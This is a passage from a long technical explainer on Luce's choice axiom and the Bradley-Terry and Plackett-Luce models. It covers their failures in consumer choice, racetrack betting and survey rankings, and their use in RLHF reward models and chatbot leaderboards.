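The odds of the middle camera over the cheapest rose from 1 to 2.6, a change of about three standard errors on the log scale, so the axiom clearly fails. If the odds had stayed constant, each of these cameras would have had a share of about 39 per cent. The evidence against regularity is weaker, because the middle camera's share rose by 7 points and the standard error of that difference, with groups of this size, is also about 7 points.

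The usual explanation is that people avoid extremes, because a middle option has only small disadvantages compared with each of the others. Huber and colleagues mention a stricter version from the earlier literature, in which a diner never orders the most expensive dish on the menu. Adding a more expensive dish makes the previously most expensive one acceptable, so its chance of being ordered rises from zero.

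The similarity effect works against the attraction and compromise effects. A new item that resembles the $240 camera should take choices mainly from that camera, but a similar item that the camera dominates may lead more people to choose the camera. Hasan and colleagues report that attraction and compromise effects often occur together, while the similarity effect is negatively related to them. Huber and colleagues warn that a study that mixes dominated options with ordinary ones will underestimate the similarity effect, because the attraction effect partly cancels it. An analyst who averages over many choice sets could find little change in the odds, even though they change a good deal in particular sets.

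### Rock, paper, scissors

Apart from the pairs that include a decoy, all the failures so far involve at least one choice set with three items, but cycles can occur with pairs alone. For example, paper beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper. To fit these results, each item's worth would have to be greater than itself.

As Fang and colleagues explain, Bradley-Terry implies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least 1/2, then A must beat C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Many other models that rate each item by a single number imply it too, so replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise doesn't remove the condition.

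Less extreme cycles do as much damage. Suppose three tennis players have styles such that X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 75 per cent of the time. The estimates depend on the schedule:

- If every pair meets equally often, the three players get equal worths, and the model predicts 50 per cent for every match.
- If X and Z never meet, the worths are 9, 3 and 1. The model then predicts that X would beat Z 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 25 per cent.

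In the second case the worths fit all the observed matches perfectly, because those matches form no circle that could contradict the model.

Cycles can also arise when each judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three jams X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds of them put X above Y, two thirds put Y above Z, and two thirds put Z above X. Noisy judges can produce the same cycle. If each judge follows Luce's axiom with worths of 9, 3 and 1 for their first, second and third favourites, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 53 per cent of the time.

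In any single order of X, Y and Z, at most two of the statements "X above Y", "Y above Z" and "Z above X" are true. The three probabilities in such a population therefore cannot add up to more than 2, however the judges differ. The tennis players' probabilities add up to 2.25, which exceeds this limit.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports the best-known experimental evidence that people's choices can form predictable cycles. One experiment used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Between neighbouring gambles, people tended to ignore the small difference in probability and take the larger prize, but between the two extremes they tended to take the better chance. Tversky had selected the eight participants for this tendency, so the experiment shows that such cycles exist but not how common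 they are.

The pattern violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that this does not show that anyone held a circular preference. A person whose order of preference varies between occasions can produce the same majorities, just as the three groups of jam judges do. They reanalysed Tversky's data and many later experiments, and found that most were compatible with people whose order is consistent on each occasion but can change between occasions. Bradley-Terry is still wrong for such a person, because worths cannot produce a cycle of majorities, whatever its cause.

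## Do the same worths govern first place and later places?

The Plackett-Luce model uses the same worths for every place in a ranking. If items A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, B is three times as likely as D to come first, so once A has won, B must still be three times as likely as D to come second. This requirement comes from Luce's Ranking Postulate, not from the choice axiom alone. Skvoretz and colleagues' data on occupational prestige did not support the postulate.

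A good test needs worths that come from somewhere other than the lower places. Horse racing provides them, because people bet on the winner.

### Harville's formula at the racetrack

At many tracks, the people who backed the winner share the money staked on all the horses, after the track has taken its cut. The fraction of the money on each horse therefore gives an estimate of its probability of winning. In 1973 the statistician David Harville proposed a way to get the probabilities of the other places from these win probabilities. Writing p(i) for the probability that horse i wins,

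P(i first, j second) = p(i) × p(j)/(1 − p(i)),

and third place adds the factor p(k)/(1 − p(i) − p(j)). This is the Plackett-Luce formula with the win probabilities as worths. Gamblers have an obvious use for it, since tracks take bets on the exact order of the first two or three horses.

The formula is correct if the running times are independent and exponential, like the ringing clocks of the first section. Only the order of finish matters, and Baker (2019) points out in *New order-statistics-based ranking models and faster computation of outcome probabilities* that stretching the time scale leaves the probabilities of the orders unchanged. The formula therefore has to be judged by its predictions, even though exponential times seem absurd for horses because the most likely ones are close to zero.

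As alternatives to Harville's formula, R. J. Henery proposed normally distributed running times in 1981, and Hal Stern proposed gamma-distributed ones in 1990. Stern's model gives Harville's formula when the gamma shape parameter is 1 and approaches Henery's model as the parameter grows. With either model, the analyst first finds the average running times that reproduce the win probabilities, then calculates the probability of each finishing order.

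In *An Approximation to Ordering Probabilities of Multi-Entry Competitions*, Lo and Bacon-Shone (1992) compared the models on the first three places. The table gives the log-likelihoods, with values closer to zero indicating a better fit.

| Races | Harville | Best gamma model tried | Henery (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1,809 races | −10,748.0 | – | −10,667.3 |
| Meadowlands, New Jersey | −2,845.9 | −2,795.8 (shape 40) | −2,792.9 |
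| Japan, 1,583 races | −8,977.6 | −8,950.4 (shape 4) | −8,986.9 |

All the models start from the same win probabilities, so they differ only in their predictions for second and third place. In Hong Kong, the normal model gave the observed result about 4.6 per cent more probability per race than Harville's formula did. That gain is small for a single race, but over 1,809 races it clearly shows that the normal model fits better. In Japan, the normal model did worse than Harville's formula, and a gamma model between the two did best.

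These comparisons also depend on the accuracy of the bets. Lo and Bacon-Shone (2008), in *Probability and Statistical Models for Racing*, raised the betting fractions to a power and estimated which power best predicted the winners. A power of 1 means the bets are accurate, and a higher power means favourites win more often than the bets imply. The estimates were 1.12 at Meadowlands, 1.07 in Japan, and 1.04 and 0.94 at the two Hong Kong tracks. If bettors underrate favourites, Harville's formula will underrate them too, which partly hides its tendency to overrate them for the lower places. This may help explain the Japanese result, but it can't fully explain it, because the bias was larger at Meadowlands and the normal model still fit best there.

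### Why a beaten favourite does worse than the formula predicts

When the shape parameter in Stern's model is a whole number r, each horse can be thought of as scoring points at random moments, at its own average rate, and finishing when it has r points. With r = 1, the finishing times are memoryless again, so the odds between the horses still running never change.

Now suppose a horse needs two points to finish, and a favourite scores at twice the rate of an outsider. In the first moments, the favourite is four times as likely to finish as the outsider, because it is twice as likely to score each of the two points. Later, a horse still running almost certainly needs only one more point, so the ratio falls towards two. Second place is decided after first, when the favourite's advantage is smaller.

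In a race between two such favourites and one outsider, each favourite wins with probability 42.9 per cent and the outsider with probability 14.2 per cent. If one favourite wins, Harville's formula gives the outsider a 24.9 per cent chance of second place, but its true chance is 27.3 per cent.

Normally distributed running times have the same effect, but more strongly. A favourite that has been beaten has probably run slower than usual, so it is less likely to come second than its win probability suggests.

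### The discount model

Henery's and Stern's models require numerical integration for each race, but Lo and Bacon-Shone noticed that the results follow a simple pattern. Under the normal model, the log odds between two horses for second place, given the winner, were always close to 0.76 times their log odds for first place. For third place, the ratio was about 0.62. Their discount model therefore uses the win probabilities for first place, raises them to the power 0.76 for second place and 0.62 for third, and rescales them each time to add up to one.

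Suppose horses A, B, C and D have win probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and A wins. The other horses' chances of finishing second are then as follows.

| Running times | Power for second place | Power for third place | B second | C second | D second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Harville) | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 48.9% | 33.5% | 17.5% |
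| Gamma, shape 4 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 48.1% | 33.6% | 18.2% |
| Normal (Henery) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 46.1% | 33.9% | 20.0% |

The odds of B over D are 3 to 1 for first place but 2.3 to 1 for second. If B comes second, the odds of C over D for third are 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

The discount model fits almost as well as the normal model it approximates. On the 1,809 Hong Kong races, its log-likelihood was −10,667.8, compared with −10,667.3 for the normal model. The powers depend somewhat on the number of runners. In Hong Kong, the power for second place averaged 0.67 in races with four horses and 0.79 in races with fourteen. With a power of 0.67, B's chance in the example would be about 45 per cent and D's about 21 per cent.

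A model that fits the lower places better can increase betting profits. Lo, Bacon-Shone and Busche (1995), in *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting*, replaced Harville's formula with the discount model in an existing betting system. Profits rose, at lower risk, on data from the United States and Hong Kong, but hardly changed in Japan, where Harville's formula had been more accurate.

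### Horses that stop trying

Another possible reason for the pattern, besides the shape of the running times, is that a jockey who can no longer win may ease the horse, which makes the finishing order behind the winner a weaker guide to ability. Johnson, Bruce and Yu (2008), in *The ordinal efficiency of betting markets*, looked for this in British races. They reasoned that placed horses earn good prize money in high-class races but very little in low-class ones, where officials and the press are also less likely to notice a horse that isn't trying.

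Johnson and colleagues raised the win probabilities implied by the bookmakers' odds to a power, as in the discount model, and tested whether the same power suited first, second and third place. They decisively rejected a common power in 1,596 low-class races but not in 588 high-class races. They suggest the difference in incentives as one explanation, along with poorer information and possible manipulation of the odds in low-class races.

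The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the high-class sample is little more than a third the size of the other. The study reports the power for first place alone, then for the first two places pooled, then for all three. A rough calculation from these figures and their standard errors separates the places:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-class races | 1.17 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
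| Low-class races | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

From first place to second, the power falls by 0.14 in high-class races and by 0.21 in low-class races. The difference between these falls is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11, so the data fit a common cause, such as the distribution of running times, about as well as they fit a difference in effort.

Baker finds the same kind of misfit in golf, where players have every reason to keep trying. The data cover 279 major championships and 822 players, with strengths estimated from the results instead of from bets. All three alternatives to Plackett-Luce fit significantly better, each raising the log-likelihood by at least 28. Baker attributes this to good players sometimes playing quite badly, since Plackett-Luce penalises very bad finishes heavily, as in the NASCAR example. Switching models mostly made small changes to the order of the players,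 chiefly in the middle.

In tennis, where every result is a paired comparison, the choice of noise distribution hardly affects predictions. Baker fitted the models to 20,552 women's matches, and normal noise gave a clearly higher log-likelihood than Bradley-Terry. But it raised the predicted probability of a set's actual winner by only about 0.0004.

### Are people's lower ranks noisier?

Survey researchers met the same problem with the Plackett-Luce model, which they usually call the rank-ordered logit or the exploded logit, according to the manual for Stata's *cmrologit* command. They write an item's log-worth as a sum of the effects of its attributes, such as price. Under the model, these effects should be the same whether the analyst uses only first choices or the whole ranking.

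The worths that govern first place often differ from those that govern later places. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this finding to Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin, who reported in 1982 that the estimates depended on how many ranks they used. In 1987 Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud observed that the estimated effects often shrink towards zero as lower ranks are included, as if people's answers became more random. They proposed multiplying the log-worths at each stage by a scale factor, which is fixed at 1 for first place and usually turns out smaller for later places.

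The discount model has the same formula, since raising a worth to the power 0.76 multiplies its logarithm by 0.76. But the two fields explain it differently, and survey researchers have mostly taken a falling scale factor as a sign that people find it hard to rank many items and know their favourites better than the rest.

Yan and Yoo show that careful respondents can produce the same pattern. They simulated people who score three options with normally distributed noise and report the exact order of their scores. The true first-choice shares are 68.6, 24.7 and 6.7 per cent. From these shares, Plackett-Luce predicts that 79 per cent of people who choose the first option will put the second option next, but only 70 per cent do. An analyst who fits Hausman and Ruud's model gets a scale factor of about 0.67 for second place and might conclude that the respondents had stopped concentrating.

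The usual test for inconsistent ranking fails in the same way. With samples of 500 people, it rejected consistency 78 per cent of the time when the noise was normal and 5 per cent when it was Gumbel. In a second simulation with five options, normal noise gave average scale factors of 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 for second, third and fourth place, much like the pattern at the racetrack.

A falling scale factor can't distinguish careless ranking from noise that isn't Gumbel, so real respondents may still rank their lower choices carelessly. Extra data on pairs could separate the two explanations. If judges rank four jams by a single set of scores, A will rank above D as often in the full rankings as when similar judges compare only A and D, whatever the noise distribution. If they choose the winner carefully and guess the rest, A will rank above D in 65 per cent of the full rankings but beat D in 80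 per cent of the direct comparisons.

### Using only the top ranks

The simplest remedy is to keep the order of the first few places and discard the order of the rest, which gives the top-n likelihood described earlier. This protects the estimates from lower places that people ranked carelessly, provided the top ranks are reliable.

Fitting the model to first choices alone can also help when the noise doesn't follow the distribution the model assumes. In Yan and Yoo's example with normal noise, the first-choice model reproduces the three first-choice shares exactly, while the model fitted to complete rankings gives the least popular option 9.3 per cent instead of 6.7. But the first-choice model still gets second place wrong, so it is more useful to a maker who wants to know which jam people will buy than to a shop that needs to know what they will take when their favourite has sold out.

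Discarding ranks also reduces precision, as it did in Han and Xu's simulations. In Yan and Yoo's simulations with Gumbel noise, a study using only first choices would need about 2.4 times as many people as one using full rankings to estimate the largest log-worth equally precisely. Bolton and Chapman (1986), in *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, used lower finishing places to improve precision because their sample had only 200 races.

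Instead of dropping the lower places, an analyst can give them less weight, for example by halving the log-likelihood of each second-place choice. But the model still assumes that the same worths apply to every place. If they don't, the estimates are a compromise that depends on the weights. The weighted terms also no longer form an ordinary likelihood, so the usual standard errors don't apply.

### Scaling the lower ranks

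Scale factors let the odds change from one place to the next, which can improve predictions of the whole ranking. This holds whether the odds change because of carelessness or the shape of the noise, so an analyst who only wants predictions doesn't have to decide between the two.

However, the scaled model is not internally consistent. With powers of 0.76 and 0.62, A ranks above D in 76 per cent of rankings of all four jams, but the same worths give A an 80 per cent chance when only those two are ranked. An analyst who has rankings of many different subsets therefore can't simply apply one set of worths to all of them, and being able to do so was the main attraction of Plackett-Luce. This causes little trouble at the racetrack, because each race has its own win probabilities.

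Henery's and Stern's models avoid the problem because they rank competitors by independent times, which makes the models internally consistent. They require a lot of computation, but this has become less of an obstacle. Baker's method calculates the probability of a complete order of 80 competitors in about 0.16 seconds on a desktop computer, although fitting the golf data still took hours.

### Modelling who can rank

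Using a single scale factor for each place assumes that all respondents are equally careful. *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (Fok, Paap and van Dijk, 2012) instead allows people to differ in how many places they can fill according to the worths. One person might rank the best two items this way and put the others in random order. Another might rank every item by its worth, and a third might order them all at random. The data don't show who belongs to which group, so the model estimates the size of each group together with the worths.

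For the ranking A, B, C, D, the groups give these probabilities:

| Places filled properly | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/24 | 0.042 |
| First | 4/10 × 1/6 | 0.067 |
| First and second | 4/10 × 3/6 × 1/2 | 0.100 |
| All | 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.133 |

If the groups are equally large, the likelihood factor is the average of the four, 0.085. Fok and colleagues report that their model avoids the bias caused by people who can't rank, and that it is more precise than using first choices alone when some people can rank more than one item. Their data, which the R Project distributes, come from 91 Dutch respondents who ranked six gaming platforms.

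Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, relax the assumption that people rank either properly or at random. In their model, each person moves between more and less careful phases while working down the list, so someone could rank the best and worst items carefully and the middle ones less carefully. The model fit rankings from a survey of political preferences much better when people could differ in this way than when they shared the same scale factors.

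Castelein and colleagues also warn that these models can misclassify judges with unusual tastes as poor rankers. The order D, C, B, A has a probability of 1/24 if the judge guesses but only 1/105 if the judge ranks by the common worths. The model of Fok and colleagues will therefore tend to classify a judge who prefers D as a guesser, even if the judge tasted the jams carefully. Castelein and colleagues reduce this risk by also letting worths vary between people.

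Differences in taste can even reverse the odds for second place, which no positive scale factor can do. In the previous section's example of drivers and bus riders, the car is the most popular first choice, but 77 per cent of the people who put the blue bus first rank the red bus second, because most of them are bus riders.

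## What do these models assume when fitted to people's judgements of chatbot answers?

Chatbot developers collect votes in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. Some votes are used to train a reward model, a program that scores individual answers, and others to rank chatbots on a leaderboard. Both uses usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula. The items it compares are answers for a reward model and chatbots for a leaderboard.

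### The two likelihoods

In reward modelling, judges compare answers to the same prompt. Most answers are new, so the developer can't estimate a separate worth for each. Instead, a neural network calculates the log-worth r(x, y) from the text of the prompt x and the answer y. A vote for answer y over answer z contributes the factor

exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, z))).

Training adjusts the network to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these factors. Fang and colleagues note that using one function for all answers makes it possible to predict preferences between answers that nobody has judged. The votes don't determine how scores for different prompts compare, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the likelihood.

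The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula, so it makes the same assumption.

A leaderboard gives each chatbot one worth. If n(i, j) is the number of votes in which chatbot i beat chatbot j, the log-likelihood is

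sum over all i and j of n(i, j) × ln(w(i) / (w(i) + w(j))).

The prompt does not appear in this formula, so a chatbot's worth depends on what users happened to ask and who voted. Votes can also be ties. For a leaderboard of answers about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) describes entering every vote twice and splitting the ties equally between the two sides.

### Whole rankings or pairs?

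A judge can also rank several answers to one prompt. The developer can treat the ranking as a single Plackett-Luce observation or break it into pairs. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI broke each ranking of K answers into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both methods converge to the true scores if judges follow Plackett-Luce and the log-worth is a linear function of known features of the text. In large samples, estimates from whole rankings have a smaller variance. Their error bound for limited samples is worse for whole rankings, but they think this is probably because their proof is loose.

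Han and Xu later derived formulas showing that breaking rankings into pairs reduces precision only modestly. The choice between fitting pairs and fitting whole rankings matters more when judges don't follow Plackett-Luce, because the two methods can then converge to different worths.

### Near-equivalent answers

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show how near-equivalent answers can make a reward model score the less popular kind higher. Suppose 60 per cent of judges like informative answers, 40 per cent like concise ones, and nobody cares about differences within a style. Offered two informative answers and one concise one, judges choose each informative answer 30 per cent of the time and the concise one 40 per cent. The fitted worth of the concise answer is then 4/3 that of each informative one, although judges would choose either informative answer over it by 60 to 40 in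 a pair.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might be more robust. Whether it helps here depends on what the judges report. The table assumes that judges who rank all three answers order equally liked ones at random.

| Judges report | Analyst fits | Worth of the concise answer, relative to each informative one |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two | Pairs | 0.67 |
| The best of three | Whole choices | 1.33 |
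| The best of three | Pairs (the winner beats each of the others) | 1.33 |
| A ranking of three | All pairs | 0.67 |
| A ranking of three | Whole rankings | 0.50 |

Breaking a choice into pairs doesn't remove the error, because the judges who like informative answers still split their votes between two of them. If the judges rank all three answers, both methods put the concise answer last, but only breaking the rankings into pairs gives the correct odds. As in the earlier bus example, the result depends on the kind of data.

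Xu and colleagues also trained reward models on answers to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The older chatbot GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, who chose its answers about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests. When each training comparison instead included one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50 per cent.

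The axiom accounts for the reversal. GPT-3.5's single answer got about 30 per cent of the choices and each GPT-4 answer about 23 per cent, so the GPT-3.5 answer had the higher fitted worth. The test is deliberately severe, using one prompt, simulated judges and three answers with much the same content. The effect should be smaller in training sets with more varied answers.

Some training methods give wrong results even with pairs, because they use the chatbot's probability of giving an answer as that answer's worth. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer an idea that the chatbot can express in 10 ways, and 40 per cent prefer one that it can express in 100 ways. To match the votes, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. The total probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the chatbot expresses the popular idea only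 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since a long answer usually has more possible wordings.

### Duplicates and disagreement in paired data

Standard reward modelling on pairs avoids both of these errors, but duplicates can still affect it when judges disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier result that the usual fit with a ridge penalty ranks answers by their average win rate if every pair gets the same number of votes. That average depends on which other answers are in the data.

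Suppose 65 per cent of judges rank three descriptions of Paris in the order art, romance, food, and the other 35 per cent rank them romance, food, art. The table shows the Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited votes and no penalty.

| Descriptions compared | Average win rate of art | Average win rate of romance | Fitted chance that art beats romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, romance | 65% | 35% | 65% |
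| Art, romance, food | 65% | 67.5% | 48% |
| Art, romance, a near-copy of romance, food | 65% | 61.7% | 53% |

Art is the first choice of 65 per cent of judges throughout. Adding food moves romance to the top of the ranking, because romance beats food every time and art does not. Adding a near-copy of romance then returns art to the top.

Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar reversal by having a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of judge. Romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. They warn that the experiment doesn't show how common such duplicates are in practice.

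Their remedy gives each answer a weight equal to the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split a weight between them, and in the Paris experiment the average scores hardly changed when copies were added. The method needs a measure of distance between texts and a definition of "all possible answers". The scores it stabilises can still be wrong. In the table, if the two romance descriptions shared one weight, the fitted chance would return to 48 per cent, although 65 per cent of judges prefer art.

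Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the population's average log-worths from paired votes, even when there are only two types of judge. For example, one answer beats another 60 per cent of the time if every judge prefers it with probability 0.6, but also if half the judges prefer it with probability 0.999 and half with probability 0.201. The average difference in log-worth is 0.41 in the first population and 2.76 in the second.

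*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), cites a related result that identifying the types of judge requires rankings of at least three answers. If half the judges rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone guessed. The full rankings show that B never comes first, which the pairwise splits can't show.

### Near-copies on a leaderboard

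Chatbots also come in families of similar models, such as successive versions or different sizes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models to test whether votes between models in the same family follow the Bradley-Terry multiplication rule. For each kind of relationship, they estimated the ratio of the actual log-odds to those implied by the difference in log-worth, using unrelated models as the baseline.

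| Relationship | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

For example, the larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Their results against the same other models implied that it would win 60.3 per cent.

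This is probably because related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a comparison between them depends on a few details. If each answer's score is treated as noisy, the noise the two models share cancels, and the better model wins more reliably. If the noise of unrelated models is uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between versions. Differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using these votes.

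The size of the effect for versions depends on how the analyst treats ties, which are more common between related models. The multiplier is 1.37 if the analyst leaves ties out and 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win for both sides. The newer data set is much smaller, but its three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004).

Two-answer votes test only the multiplication rule, so Bakshi and colleagues also had language models choose among three answers. When choices were pooled over prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from its twin, which contradicts constant odds. The log-odds shifted by 0.10, or about 11 per cent in the odds. Within single prompts the shift was smaller, and clear for only two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from mixing prompts on which the related models do well with prompts on which they do badly.

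Entering the same model more than once can distort a leaderboard even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company can benefit from doing this, because each copy gets its own random draw of votes. If two companies each enter one equally good model, each company comes first half the time. If one of them adds a second copy and every pair of entries gets the same number of votes, all three entries are equally likely to come first, so that company's chance rises to two thirds.

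Luck matters on Chatbot Arena because the leading models are close. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the one in twentieth place only 58 per cent of the time. They propose that companies rank their own entries. If the fitted scores put some entries in a different order from the company's ranking, the leaderboard would give those entries the lowest of their scores, which would remove most of the gain from entering copies. More votes also reduce this problem, but they would not close the gap between the two Llama models' actual and predicted results.

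### When do paired votes fit a score at all?

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a condition based on how the data arise. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. Let p(y) be the probability that the chosen answer is y, and q(y) the probability that the rejected answer is y. Then "y beat z" appears with probability p(y)q(z) and "z beat y" with probability p(z)q(y), so the odds of y over z are

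(p(y)/q(y)) / (p(z)/q(z)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with worth p(y)/q(y). Conversely, whenever worths fit the win probabilities, some process of this kind would produce the same probabilities. A developer can make the good and bad answers independent by using a separate generator for each. Creating each good answer by editing a bad one makes them dependent, because the good answer then appears mainly beside its own draft. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit in that case.

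If no worths fit the true probabilities exactly, maximum likelihood with enough votes still finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to them, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average loss in log-likelihood from using the wrong probabilities). Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two developers who ask the same judges about different pairs can therefore get different scores, just as the tennis players' estimated worths depended on the schedule.

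### Can the scores be useful when the probabilities are wrong?

A developer who only wants to pick the better of two answers needs the right order, not the right odds. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two data sets with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed Bradley-Terry and one that did not. After 131,072 comparisons, the results were:

| | Bradley-Terry true | Bradley-Terry false |
|---|---|---|
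| Typical error in the scores | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| Average error in the win probabilities | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The method found the target scores about equally well in both cases, but the probabilities stayed wrong in the second. But the researchers constructed the violation to leave the target unchanged. In the Paris example, the violation also changes the order.

They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 real comparisons from each of four public data sets. The models put test answers in the correct order 74 to 82 per cent of the time. However, another reward model had supplied the correct order. It gives each answer a single score, so the test could not include cycles.

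The leaderboard evidence is more reassuring, because Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for relatedness barely changed the order of the models. On votes they had kept out of the fit, the plain scores put the odds between related models about 9 per cent too close to even. A user choosing between unrelated chatbots loses little by relying on the ordinary leaderboard, but a company checking whether its new version beats the old one should count the direct votes between them.

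Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) argue in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* that if people's true preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, training based on it may never converge to those preferences, however many votes the developer collects. Their method doesn't use Bradley-Terry, but it assumes, as an approximation, that judges would approve of the same share of the original chatbot's answers for every prompt.

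Training a chatbot also depends on the size of the differences between scores. The usual RLHF objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original chatbot, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability times its worth to the power 1/β, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If β is 0.1, the worth ratio of 4/3 in Xu and colleagues' example multiplies the odds of the concise answer over an informative one by about 18. The correct ratio of 2/3 would divide those odds by about 58.

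Even with a correctly specified model, a developer who always picks the answer with the highest score can pick a poor one that scores highly only because the data contain little information about it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four possible answers in which the expected loss from this policy is at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. If the developer lowers the scores of answers that the data cover poorly, the loss shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate.

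## Which models relax the axiom, and what do they cost?

The right replacement for Luce's axiom depends on why the odds between two items change when other items are added or removed. Judges may differ, some items may resemble each other, or an item's value may depend on what else is on offer.

### Mixtures for judges who differ

If a population has several groups, each with its own worths, the probability of a ranking is

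P(ranking) = sum over groups of (group's share of the population) × (Plackett-Luce probability under that group's worths).

Two groups are enough to model the car and bus rankings, in which half the commuters put the car first and half put it last. As in the earlier example, the groups are drivers and bus riders in equal numbers, but each group now gives its preferred transport a worth of x instead of 9. The other worths are still 1.

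| | Car first | Car between the buses | Car last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of worths, fitted to complete rankings | 28.1% | 31.5% | 40.4% |
| Two groups, x = 9 | 43.5% | 12.9% | 43.5% |
| Two groups, x = 100 | 49.3% | 1.5% | 49.3% |
| Truth | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The match becomes exact only as x grows without limit, because finite worths never rule out an order completely.

A mixture violates the axiom but is internally consistent, because each group's rankings are. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) calculates the probability of a subset ranking by averaging the groups' Plackett-Luce probabilities for it. An analyst can therefore leave out jams that a judge never tasted. But if one judge supplies several reports, the analyst has to multiply their probabilities within each group before averaging, because the judge belongs to only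 one group.

Mollica and Tardella fit mixtures with the EM algorithm, which repeats two steps:

1. Use the current worths and shares to calculate each judge's probability of belonging to each group.
2. Set each group's share to the average of those probabilities, and update its worths with Hunter's formula, counting each judge in proportion to the probability of membership.

With x = 9, a commuter who reports "car, blue bus, red bus" has a 94 per cent probability of being a driver, and one who reports "blue bus, car, red bus" has a 63 per cent probability. The second ranking therefore counts towards both groups.

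The log-likelihood of a mixture isn't concave, so the algorithm can stop at a local maximum. Analysts therefore usually run it from several starting points. They also have to choose the number of groups.

### Can the data identify the groups?

Fang and colleagues call mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". One reason is that different mixtures can give exactly the same probabilities. Here are two populations of commuters:

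| | Share | Worths of car, blue bus, red bus |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% | 1, 2, 2 |
| | 80% | 3, 1, 1 |
| Population 2 | 70% | 4, 3, 3 |
| | 30% | 8, 1, 1 |

In both populations the car comes first in 52.0 per cent of rankings, second in 29.3 per cent and last in 18.7 per cent, with the buses in random order. An analyst who found the first solution would report a minority that prefers buses, although both groups prefer the car in the second. Because the two populations produce the same distribution of rankings, no number of complete rankings could show which solution is right.

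In this example, all items but one have equal worths, a construction from Zhao, Piech and Xia's *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). They prove that with n items, a mixture of (n + 1)/2 or more groups is not identifiable from complete rankings, meaning that at least some mixtures give the same ranking probabilities as a different mixture. A mixture of two groups is therefore not identifiable with three items, but it is with four or more.

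The result affects a published analysis by Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy, who fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election. Even three blocs are too many to identify uniquely when there are only five candidates, as there were in that election. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit those ballots equally well.

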